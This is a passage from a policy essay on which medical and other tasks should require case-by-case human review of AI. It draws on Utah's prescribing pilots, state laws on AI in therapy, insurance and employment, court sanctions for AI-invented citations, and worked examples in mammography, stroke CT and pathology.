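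The state made a better argument in May, when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) said that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue, with little attention to recent test results, though it admitted that national data on this are limited. Pharmacists in most states can also give an emergency refill using only their dispensing records. If many patients never get the reassessment that the board described, the pilot should not have to match it.

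But the memo also conceded that a pharmacist usually meets the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. It said the drug list excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed requiring blood tests for several drugs still on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and deleting the statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". A later presentation to the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists one removed drug and clearer liability terms among the changes.

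### What have the first results shown?

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

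A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. This measure is generous because it counts a renewal as appropriate even if the other doctor had doubts. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

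A larger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient about fainting, the reviewer would see no mention of it and might reasonably approve the drug. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state says reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. That is reassuring about its ordinary decisions, but it can't show whether the AI left out a question it should have asked.

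The first stage is also too small to detect rare harm. If all 250 patients got one renewal each and none involved a serious error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about one in 83. If the same were true of all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the bound would be about one in 420. Both figures assume that the reviewers would notice every serious error.

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that on 4 November 2026 the pilot was still in its first stage, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. So far, Utah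 has tested AI that prepares renewals for a doctor, but not the more controversial part of the plan.

### Acne creams and a stricter test for reducing review

Utah announced three more pilots in October 2026. One, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its software can write a patient's first prescription. The software scores acne from photographs of the face and chooses from eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions before they go out for the first 100 patients and after they go out for the next 400, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The licensing board, which Utah had not consulted about Doctronic, chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

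Nolla must also meet two numerical conditions before each reduction in review. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that doctors must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and that it must identify every patient who should not receive the drug. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the first condition, although the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

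The second condition is more useful, because a harmless disagreement about which cream to use shouldn't count as much as a dangerous prescription. A hundred patients are too few to rule out a rare mistake, but the usual side effects of these creams are redness, dryness and peeling, so Utah is taking a smaller risk here than it does by letting Doctronic renew blood thinners.

### Psychotherapy: the therapist must do the work herself

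Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only a licensed professional may provide therapy. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and to draft treatment plans that she reviews and approves. The AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own, hold therapeutic conversations with her clients or detect their emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

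The law requires a person to conduct the therapy conversation because a chatbot could cause harm, such as by encouraging a patient's suicidal thoughts, before anyone reviews the exchange. Having a therapist approve every message would prevent this, but she would then be doing most of the work of therapy.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the ban has reduced harm. It covers only services offered as therapy, so a lonely person can still confide in a general chatbot. If the ban removes specialised products and people turn to general chatbots instead, some may end up with something less safe.

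The ban may also rule out products that work. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, in a randomised trial of 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and researchers monitored the conversations, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or safe without supervision. But Illinois makes no exception for a chatbot that does well in such a trial.

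California's Senate Bill 903 would have banned AI from communicating directly with psychotherapy patients unless the FDA had cleared the product, according to Holland & Knight. It would also have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and decisions about who needs care first. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2026 because he thought its definitions were broad enough to harm clinical tools that were never meant to replace therapy.

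### Insurance: software may approve care but not refuse it

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent licensed professional must make those decisions, taking into account the patient's history and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment. The law doesn't prevent software from approving a request.

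A 2023 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica showed how little review a human decision can involve. Over two months in 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to consider a patient's medical history. Software picked out tests that didn't match an approved list of diagnoses, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system didn't deny anyone care because it mostly covered cheap tests that patients had already had, but those patients could still be left with the bill.

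SB 1120 forbids that kind of review in the cases it covers, because it requires the professional to consider each patient's circumstances. But it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to publish how long their reviewers take. A patient who receives a refusal can't easily tell whether a doctor read her file.

A regulator also can't rely on patients to expose wrong refusals. In 2023, people in private Medicare plans appealed against about 12% of refusals of advance approval, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those they challenged, according to the health research organisation KFF. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals may be lower among the rest, but many patients evidently went without care that insurers would have approved on appeal.

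### Employment: a manager must find other evidence

From 1 July 2027, California's Senate Bill 947 will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone. A person will have to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as the worker's personnel file, a supervisor's review or the work itself, as Holland & Knight explain.

This is more demanding than asking a manager to review the software's result. If the software rates a warehouse worker as unproductive, the manager must find out what the worker did before agreeing with the score. The equivalent rule in radiology would require a radiologist to examine the X-ray before confirming a cancer score.

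A manager who already knows the software's rating may search the file for evidence that supports it, which is the same anchoring problem. SB 947 would work better if the manager assessed the worker's performance before seeing the rating.

### Lawyers must check their citations, and some still don't

A lawyer who signs a document filed in an American federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that her legal arguments have a proper basis. This duty is much older than generative AI. In 2024 the American Bar Association confirmed in an ethics opinion that lawyers must check AI output as thoroughly as the task requires.

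In the best-known breach, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and a New York judge fined them and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Penalties have since become harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. Two months later, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were invented.

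Fines and publicity have not stopped people from submitting invented material to courts. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions involving such material. The database counts only the failures that courts noticed, so it can't show what share of lawyers check their work.

These failures are in one respect more discouraging than a radiologist's missed tumour. A lawyer can find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, so the people in these decisions mostly skipped an easy check rather than failing at a hard one, even though they were required to sign. But the other side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every citation, and the judge can look them up too. If a radiologist signs a report without looking at the X-ray, nobody in a similar position will check it.

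### Why airliners still need two pilots

Large passenger aircraft fly with at least two pilots, although an autopilot does most of the flying. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rests. A study published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2025 concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as two.

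The risks identified in the study include a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, and a resting colleague needing time to wake up fully before taking over. A lone pilot also has nobody to notice her mistakes. These problems are rare, but a crew may have only minutes to deal with one, and hundreds of people may die if the crew fails.

EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove the second pilot, and they had not shown that flying with one pilot at the controls was as safe. EASA did not find that it was more dangerous. The same burden of proof in breast screening would not always require keeping the second radiologist, because the MASAI trial tested replacing one radiologist with AI for most mammograms. It would be harder to justify removing the last radiologist, because there is much less evidence on that.

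### Which differences matter for radiology?

Software can release a potassium result because it is a measurement that a laboratory can check directly. Whether a patient should stay on an antidepressant is a judgment that depends on how she feels, what else she has tried and which side effects she will tolerate. Reading an X-ray falls between the two. The patient usually either has a tumour or doesn't, but the hospital may not find out for months, and deciding whether to order a scan for a faint shadow involves judgment.

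**Approving or refusing.** SB 1120 lets insurers' software approve treatment but requires a professional to refuse it, and Doctronic's software likewise passes doubtful requests to a doctor. This protects people from wrongful refusals, but an approval can also cause harm if the drug is no longer safe. In radiology, a normal X-ray result works like a refusal for a patient with a missed tumour, because the tumour goes untreated. Applying the insurance rule to radiology would let software send patients for more tests but require a radiologist to tell them that they need none. Fleishon and Haffty suggested a similar approach to the FDA. ChestLink and Vara's system do the opposite, using software to identify patients who need no more tests and leaving the others to radiologists.

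Occupations differ in how soon an error appears. In law, an opponent may expose an invented court case within weeks, but a woman with a missed breast cancer may feel well for a year or more. A screening programme therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety and has to look for errors itself. With a pilot or a suicidal patient, harm can happen so quickly that a person who reviews the case the next day can no longer help.

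### When accuracy is beside the point

Suppose an employer's software is right about 99 of every 100 workers it recommends dismissing. A worker whose output fell because her equipment was broken will want to explain this to someone before she loses her job. A worker whom the software assessed correctly may also want to speak to someone, because she may have a reason that deserves sympathy. Article 22 of the GDPR reflects this idea. Where it allows solely automated decisions under a contract or with consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

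Higher accuracy doesn't remove the worker's claim to a hearing, though it may affect what kind she should get. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that a state must give people a hearing before it ends their welfare payments. In 1976 it ruled that the procedure a government owes someone depends on the risk of a wrong decision, what she stands to lose, and what more procedure would cost. A hearing after the decision may sometimes be enough, but that approach is weak if people don't appeal, and the insurance figures show that most patients never do.

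The right to be heard matters less when a radiologist reads a scan, because a patient's arguments can't change whether she has a tumour. She can say that she has lost weight or coughed blood, which may change how someone reads the image, and she should have a say in whether to have a biopsy. But requiring a radiologist's signature doesn't give her either opportunity if the two never speak. A patient who wants to be heard would gain more from a conversation with her own doctor and the right to ask for a human reading.

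## How should a regulator decide which tasks need a human?

A regulator should decide task by task and require a person to review each case only if the review prevents more harm than it causes. Some tasks also need a person for reasons other than safety. To apply this test, the regulator must first define what counts as one task.

### Should the rule cover a profession, a device or a task?

California's AB 1979 partly regulates by profession, barring AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed people. This kind of rule is easy to state and covers uses that nobody foresaw, and existing licensing boards can enforce it. But it treats radiologists' tasks alike, whether they are checking a feeding tube or diagnosing a brain tumour.

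Some researchers would license the software too. Eric Bressman and three colleagues discussed the idea in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Bressman told Penn LDI that states that try it should set clear standards rather than let developers set the terms. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Hodges (2026) quotes a similar proposal for systems that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review".

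A medical licence works because training makes a doctor broadly competent. Software that reads mammograms well may be useless on a head CT, so its licence would have to list the tasks it is allowed to do. *Beyond the Exam*, an essay in Becker's Hospital Review, adds that passing tests doesn't show whether anyone can hold a system accountable as they would a physician.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, responds differently to the licensing proposals. He writes that an AI agent (software that takes actions such as ordering tests) is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarises his article.

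That is an argument for regulating the device and its intended use. A device regulator can test the manufacturer's claims and limit them to certain patients, as Vara's certificate does by excluding women with symptoms. However, one program may reorder the queue, mark nodules and draft reports, and a single rule for the whole program will be too strict for some functions or too lax for others. The UK's national commission on AI in healthcare therefore recommends regulating each medical function of such products, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*.

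Device law and professional law can also conflict. Penn LDI reports that Doctronic's prescription software seems to meet the FDA's definition of a device, while Utah and the company say that prescribing is medical practice, which states regulate.

A rule about tasks can follow the risk more closely, because closing a mammogram as normal and recalling a woman for tests carry different risks even if the same software does both. But tasks are hard to separate. A radiologist looking for cancer may also notice a damaged implant, and a company could split a risky job into small pieces that each look safe.

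The task is still the best unit for deciding whether a case needs a human. To prevent a task from being split into smaller ones, the regulator can define it by the result the patient receives. "Reporting a chest X-ray as normal" would then include every disease that such a report normally rules out. Device law can limit the software to that task, and professional law can determine who is qualified to review it.

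### How do published frameworks grade autonomy?

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) grades each combination of a task and an action in the workflow where a hospital uses it. The table pairs the paper's five levels with illustrative examples from radiology.

| Level | Radiology example |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Displays the guideline on small lung nodules |
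| A1: advisory decision support | Scores a patient's nodule as probably cancer |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an order for a CT scan, which a radiologist must approve |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Sends out reports on clearly normal mammograms |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Decides when a patient needs her next scan, books it and revises the plan |

The boundary between A2 and A3 separates arrangements with a human in the loop from those without one. At A2, a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case. A consultant who releases forty unread reports authorises them explicitly but isn't informed, so the arrangement counts as A3.

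The level alone doesn't show how dangerous a system is. Software that reorders a queue arguably belongs at A3 too, because the new order takes effect without approval, but it usually does less harm than software that closes examinations. Liu and Liu therefore also want a record of what the system may do and under which conditions. They also want a *safety case*, which justifies this authority with evidence from the place of use. They say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate, and they don't treat A4 as the goal. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

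Two groups that write model bills for American states use simpler distinctions. The Cicero Institute separates informational from autonomous AI, and preventive from critical conditions. The second distinction could mislead, since breast screening is preventive but a missed cancer can be fatal. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* exempts software that only advises a licensed provider who keeps independent authority and responsibility. Like AB 1979, this exemption doesn't depend on whether the provider uses that authority.

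The American Medical Association (AMA) has moved towards grading oversight by evidence. In August, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that the AMA insisted on keeping doctors central to care. The AMA's October framework for AI agents says that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence" and that oversight can change as evidence does, according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework covers what the AI does, the evidence that it works, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under what oversight, and who is accountable. The AMA's willingness to let oversight change is notable because it is a doctors' association, but the framework isn't binding.

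Sharfstein's article sets out six principles, several of which concern the conditions under which an agent is used. A patient may come to trust an agent that adjusts her blood pressure medicine if her own physician recommended it, but the same agent may be riskier for people who have no doctor. Sharfstein wants clinicians and professional organisations to work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it relates to human clinicians and who can have access to it. He also wants someone independent to check promotional claims.

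His approach suits screening software. A programme that invites every woman back in two years has another chance to find a cancer the software missed, whereas an app that reads mammograms women upload may not. A regulator that names the right conditions must still decide how well the software has to perform under them. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95% accuracy would be enough for software that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said at a conference in New York, according to Tanner.

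### The questions a regulator has to answer

Between them, these proposals and the objections to them raise five questions:

1. **How bad is an error, and can anyone reverse it?** An unnecessary scan causes worry and inconvenience, but an unnecessary operation may remove a healthy breast.
2. **Does the human make the result more accurate?** The AMA's questions, as Kallur summarises them, ask for evidence about the AI but not about the person checking it. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a paper arguing that supervision may sometimes reduce accuracy. It reports that people resisted algorithms' advice in 75% of studies on the subject, and that experts resisted most.
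3. **Would anyone notice a failure?** An untreated brain bleed usually becomes obvious much sooner than a missed breast cancer.
4. **Can the patient contest the result?** She needs to know that software produced it and to have someone who can reconsider it.
5. **What does waiting for a human cost?** In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who has joined an AI company argues that many Americans are choosing between AI and no care, not between AI and a trusted doctor.

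### Comparing the harm prevented with the harm added

For safety, these questions lead to one comparison. A regulator should require a person to review each case if:

*P* > *W* + *D*

*P* is the harm the review prevents, *W* is the harm from wrongly overruling the software, and *D* is the harm from delay, including delay for other patients while the reviewer is busy. The earlier checking formula counts only missed disease, whereas this comparison also counts false alarms and time, and gives more weight to worse errors.

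*P* should count only what the review adds to other safeguards. For example, if a monthly audit would reveal a fault anyway, *P* should count only the patients the review protects before that audit.

Comparing the three quantities requires a common unit, and people will disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. The regulator can instead calculate the number at which the review does as much harm as good. People can then argue about whether one missed cancer is worse than that many unnecessary biopsies.

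The comparison also explains why Anderson's question has no general answer. Software with 80% accuracy might be good enough on a ward where nobody else is watching for sepsis, but even 95% might be too low on one where nurses already do better.

### What the comparison leaves out

**Rights.** A patient may be entitled to a human decision even if it doesn't make her care safer. *Beyond the Exam* argues that some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, make a narrower claim in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They say AI can't take over a doctor's responsibility for weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and owning the outcome of treatment. Their argument is more persuasive for a decision to operate than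 for a normal mammogram, where the radiologist usually has no treatment to choose.

Loss of trust harms health if it leads women to stop attending screening, and a regulator could count that harm if someone measured it. *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, a UK government announcement, reports that in research for the commission the public broadly supported AI in healthcare but wanted strong safety standards, "meaningful human oversight" and openness about its use. Those conditions don't necessarily require a person to review every case.

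The comparison also omits *skills*, which radiologists maintain by reading scans. This justifies having them read some cases, but the right number depends on how much practice they need, not on the risk to current patients. A regulator who requires human review for this reason should say so, because hospitals could then provide the practice with training cases.

### A clearly normal screening mammogram

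Suppose software labels 60,000 standard mammograms as clearly normal, as in the earlier example. At PRAIM's rates, two radiologists who read them all would find about 14 cancers (*P*). They would also recall about 636 healthy women (*W*) and spend about 1,300 hours that they could have given to other patients (*D*). The women screened would lose little by waiting a few more days for a result.

Finding each cancer would therefore take about 93 hours of reading and cause about 45 false alarms. Radiologists in AITIC's standard strategy, who read every examination, caused between six and seven false alarms per cancer. As in MASAI, some of the cancers found might never become dangerous.

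These figures favour letting the software close the examinations, with audits to check that the cancer rate stays this low. Someone who thinks an earlier diagnosis is worth 45 false alarms and 93 hours should still require a radiologist.

The answer may differ for tomosynthesis. In AITIC, radiologists found about ten cancers per 10,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations, which would mean 60 cancers here. If they recalled the same number of women in total, there would be about ten false alarms per cancer, not much worse than in ordinary screening. That rate is very uncertain, but until there is better evidence, it supports requiring a radiologist. The task definition should therefore specify the type of scan.

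### An emergency head CT

A patient arrives at hospital with sudden weakness on one side of her body. If a clot is blocking blood to her brain, a clot-dissolving drug may help, but it can kill her if her brain is bleeding. Doctors need a CT scan to rule out a bleed, and a wrong or slow result can cause permanent damage.

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 such scans (all figures here are invented). One hundred show a bleed, and 50 belong to patients with a clot who would benefit from the drug. The software finds 95 of the bleeds and wrongly flags one in ten of the other patients, including five of the 50 with a clot. A radiologist catches 60% of the missed bleeds, dismisses 1% of the correct alarms and dismisses the false alarms for four of those five clot patients.

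| Effect of requiring a radiologist | She answers in 10 minutes | She answers in 2 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed bleeds she catches | 3 | 3 |
| Bleeds she wrongly dismisses | 1 | 1 |
| Wrongly flagged clot patients she clears | 4 | 4 |
| Total delay for the other 45 clot patients | 7.5 hours | 90 hours |

If she answers in ten minutes, the review corrects seven dangerous errors and adds one. Most people would accept a ten-minute wait for that. If she takes two hours, the requirement might do more harm than good, because 45 patients lose brain tissue while they wait and her corrections may come too late to help the other seven.

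A hospital without a radiologist at night could have the emergency doctor look at the scan before giving the drug, and have a radiologist read it in the morning. The hospital should test its night staff first, because a doctor who isn't good enough could add more errors than she corrects. If she caught only 40% of the bleeds the software missed and dismissed 3% of its correct alarms, she would catch two bleeds and wrongly dismiss about three.

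The software can alert the stroke team without anyone's approval, because waiting for it would defeat the purpose of an alert. It shouldn't issue the final report alone if it checks only for bleeding, since the scan might also show a tumour or a fracture.

### A cancer diagnosis that leads to surgery

After a doctor takes a needle sample from a woman's suspicious lump, a pathologist normally examines the tissue and decides whether it is cancer. In another example with invented figures, software does this for 1,000 women, 300 of whom have cancer. It correctly identifies 297 of them and wrongly diagnoses cancer in seven of the other 700. A pathologist then reviews all 304 positive results. She corrects five of the seven false diagnoses but dismisses three of the 297 real cancers.

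The review prevents up to five unnecessary operations but leaves three more women with untreated cancer, which may well be worse. A rule that required only that a pathologist review each diagnosis could therefore cause harm, even with a fairly good pathologist.

The solution is to specify what happens when the pathologist and the software disagree. They disagree on only eight of the 304 samples, so a second pathologist could examine those. If the second pathologist settled all eight correctly, the review would prevent the five operations without missing any more cancers. A few women would wait some days longer, but delay rarely matters as much here as it does in a stroke. Of the three tasks, this one has the strongest safety case for a human in the loop, because the error is irreversible and the delay does little harm.

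Even a perfect diagnosis of breast cancer wouldn't settle how to treat it. One woman may prefer losing the whole breast to having radiotherapy, and another may not want an operation at all. Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor should discuss these choices with the patient however accurate the software becomes.

### Where would reasonable people disagree?

Some people think a regulator is more responsible for a death caused by software it authorised than for a death in a queue it failed to shorten, so they will want to require human review more often than the comparison suggests. Others will reply that the two deaths matter equally. The first view has some merit, because a regulator can investigate and withdraw a product much more easily than it can fix a shortage of doctors, but the regulator shouldn't ignore the patients in the queue.

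People also disagree about unequal care. If software may act alone only where no radiologist is available, patients in poorer areas will get software and those in richer areas will get doctors. Requiring a radiologist everywhere looks fairer, but it could leave patients in poorer areas waiting two hours for a head CT result.

California's Senate Bill 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but not decide what the score meant without a professional's approval. TechNet, a technology industry group, said this would create "a clinician bottleneck" during a shortage of mental health workers. Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, defended the bill. She cited Sharfstein's example of a counselling agent that may help someone who uses it in moderation but harm someone who uses it for more than 12 hours a day, and argued that a clinician can tell the two cases apart.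 According to Nonalgorithmic, Governor Newsom objected in his veto message to requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions, among other things. Neither side had figures for how many wrong decisions clinicians would have corrected, so neither could show whether the delay was worthwhile.

When such figures are missing, the burden of proof for surgery should fall on whoever wants to remove the human, because a wrong decision could be irreversible. For moving urgent scans to the front of a queue, it should fall on whoever wants to require human approval, because approval would certainly cause a delay and might bring no benefit.

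### How should the rule change as evidence grows?

A task can stop needing human review when the software improves and need it again after a faulty update. The main ways of changing a rule differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Route | If nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mandate | Review continues | It continues after it has stopped helping |
| Staged release | Review stays at its present level | The targets for reducing it are too easy |
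| Expiry date on the mandate | Review ends | Software takes over without enough evidence |
| Expiry date on the permission | Full review returns | Patients lose a system that works |
| Mandatory return to human reading | Full review returns once a trigger is met | The trigger reacts too slowly |

A fixed mandate is the easiest rule to enforce, and it makes sense where human review is needed for reasons other than accuracy, as with the decision to operate. For reading scans, a fixed mandate would be based on the software that existed when legislators wrote it.

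Staged release starts with full review and reduces it as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's pilots. The UK's commission recommends a similar approach, which it compares to British learner drivers' L-plates. Healthcare professionals would try new AI models under close supervision before wider use, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. The commission also wants powers to withdraw approval from products that stop working and to penalise their developers. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this didn't immediately change the law.

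Updates complicate staged release because the evidence comes from the old version. The commission recommends *predetermined change control plans*, in which the regulator approves certain future changes in advance, as Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* explains. A sensible rule would let a pre-approved update keep its current level of review and send any larger change back to an earlier stage.

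An expiry date can apply to the mandate for human review or to the permission to skip it. If the mandate expires, companies that want less review benefit from a deadlocked legislature. Letting the permission expire instead means they have to produce evidence in time to renew it, which is safer for tasks such as closing mammograms, where failures can go unnoticed for years.

The Cicero Institute's model bill would make it harder to restore human review, because a state board would need a two-thirds vote to adopt any rule restricting what AI may do. Even if an audit showed that software was missing cancers, just over a third of the board could block a new restriction. Liu and Liu's proposal suits such a case better because it would withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions that justified it no longer held.

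For clearly normal mammograms, the best combination is probably staged release, a permission that expires, and a mandatory return to human reading when monitoring finds a problem. Staged release limits the harm from software that was never good enough, the expiry date requires someone to review the evidence again, and the return to human reading limits the harm from software that gets worse.

### What if the radiologists have already gone?

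The main objection to staged release is that it may be irreversible. Once software closes most normal examinations, hospitals will employ fewer radiologists and train fewer new ones. If the software fails five years later, the law may require a return to human reading when there are too few radiologists to do it. The regulator would have to choose between tolerating faulty software and suspending the service.

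How serious this is depends on the task. For the typical screening site described earlier, a return to double reading would add about 2,300 readings a month. At PRAIM's 39 seconds each, that is about 25 hours, which a few radiologists could cover with overtime. If a faulty update affected a hundred such sites at once, they would need about 2,500 hours a month, or the full-time work of 16 or 17 radiologists. A national programme could probably find them if it had planned for this. But radiologists who had lost practice would be slower, and CT scans would take far longer to read because they contain many more images.

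The regulator can require a hospital, at each stage of reducing human review, to keep enough qualified readers to take over if the software fails. The hospital could show this by returning to full human reading for one week a year, and its readers could stay in practice by doing the audits. The regulator could refuse further reductions if the hospital had cut its training posts. It should check this before each reduction, because the hospital will not have time to train readers once the software has failed.

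A reserve costs money, so the hospital will save less than it would by cutting staff as far as the software allows. Some hospitals will press the regulator to relax the condition, and the regulator may give in, so the condition doesn't fully answer the objection. But a fixed mandate doesn't guarantee a supply of radiologists either. Portsmouth's hospital lacked trained readers despite its legal duty to have every X-ray evaluated.
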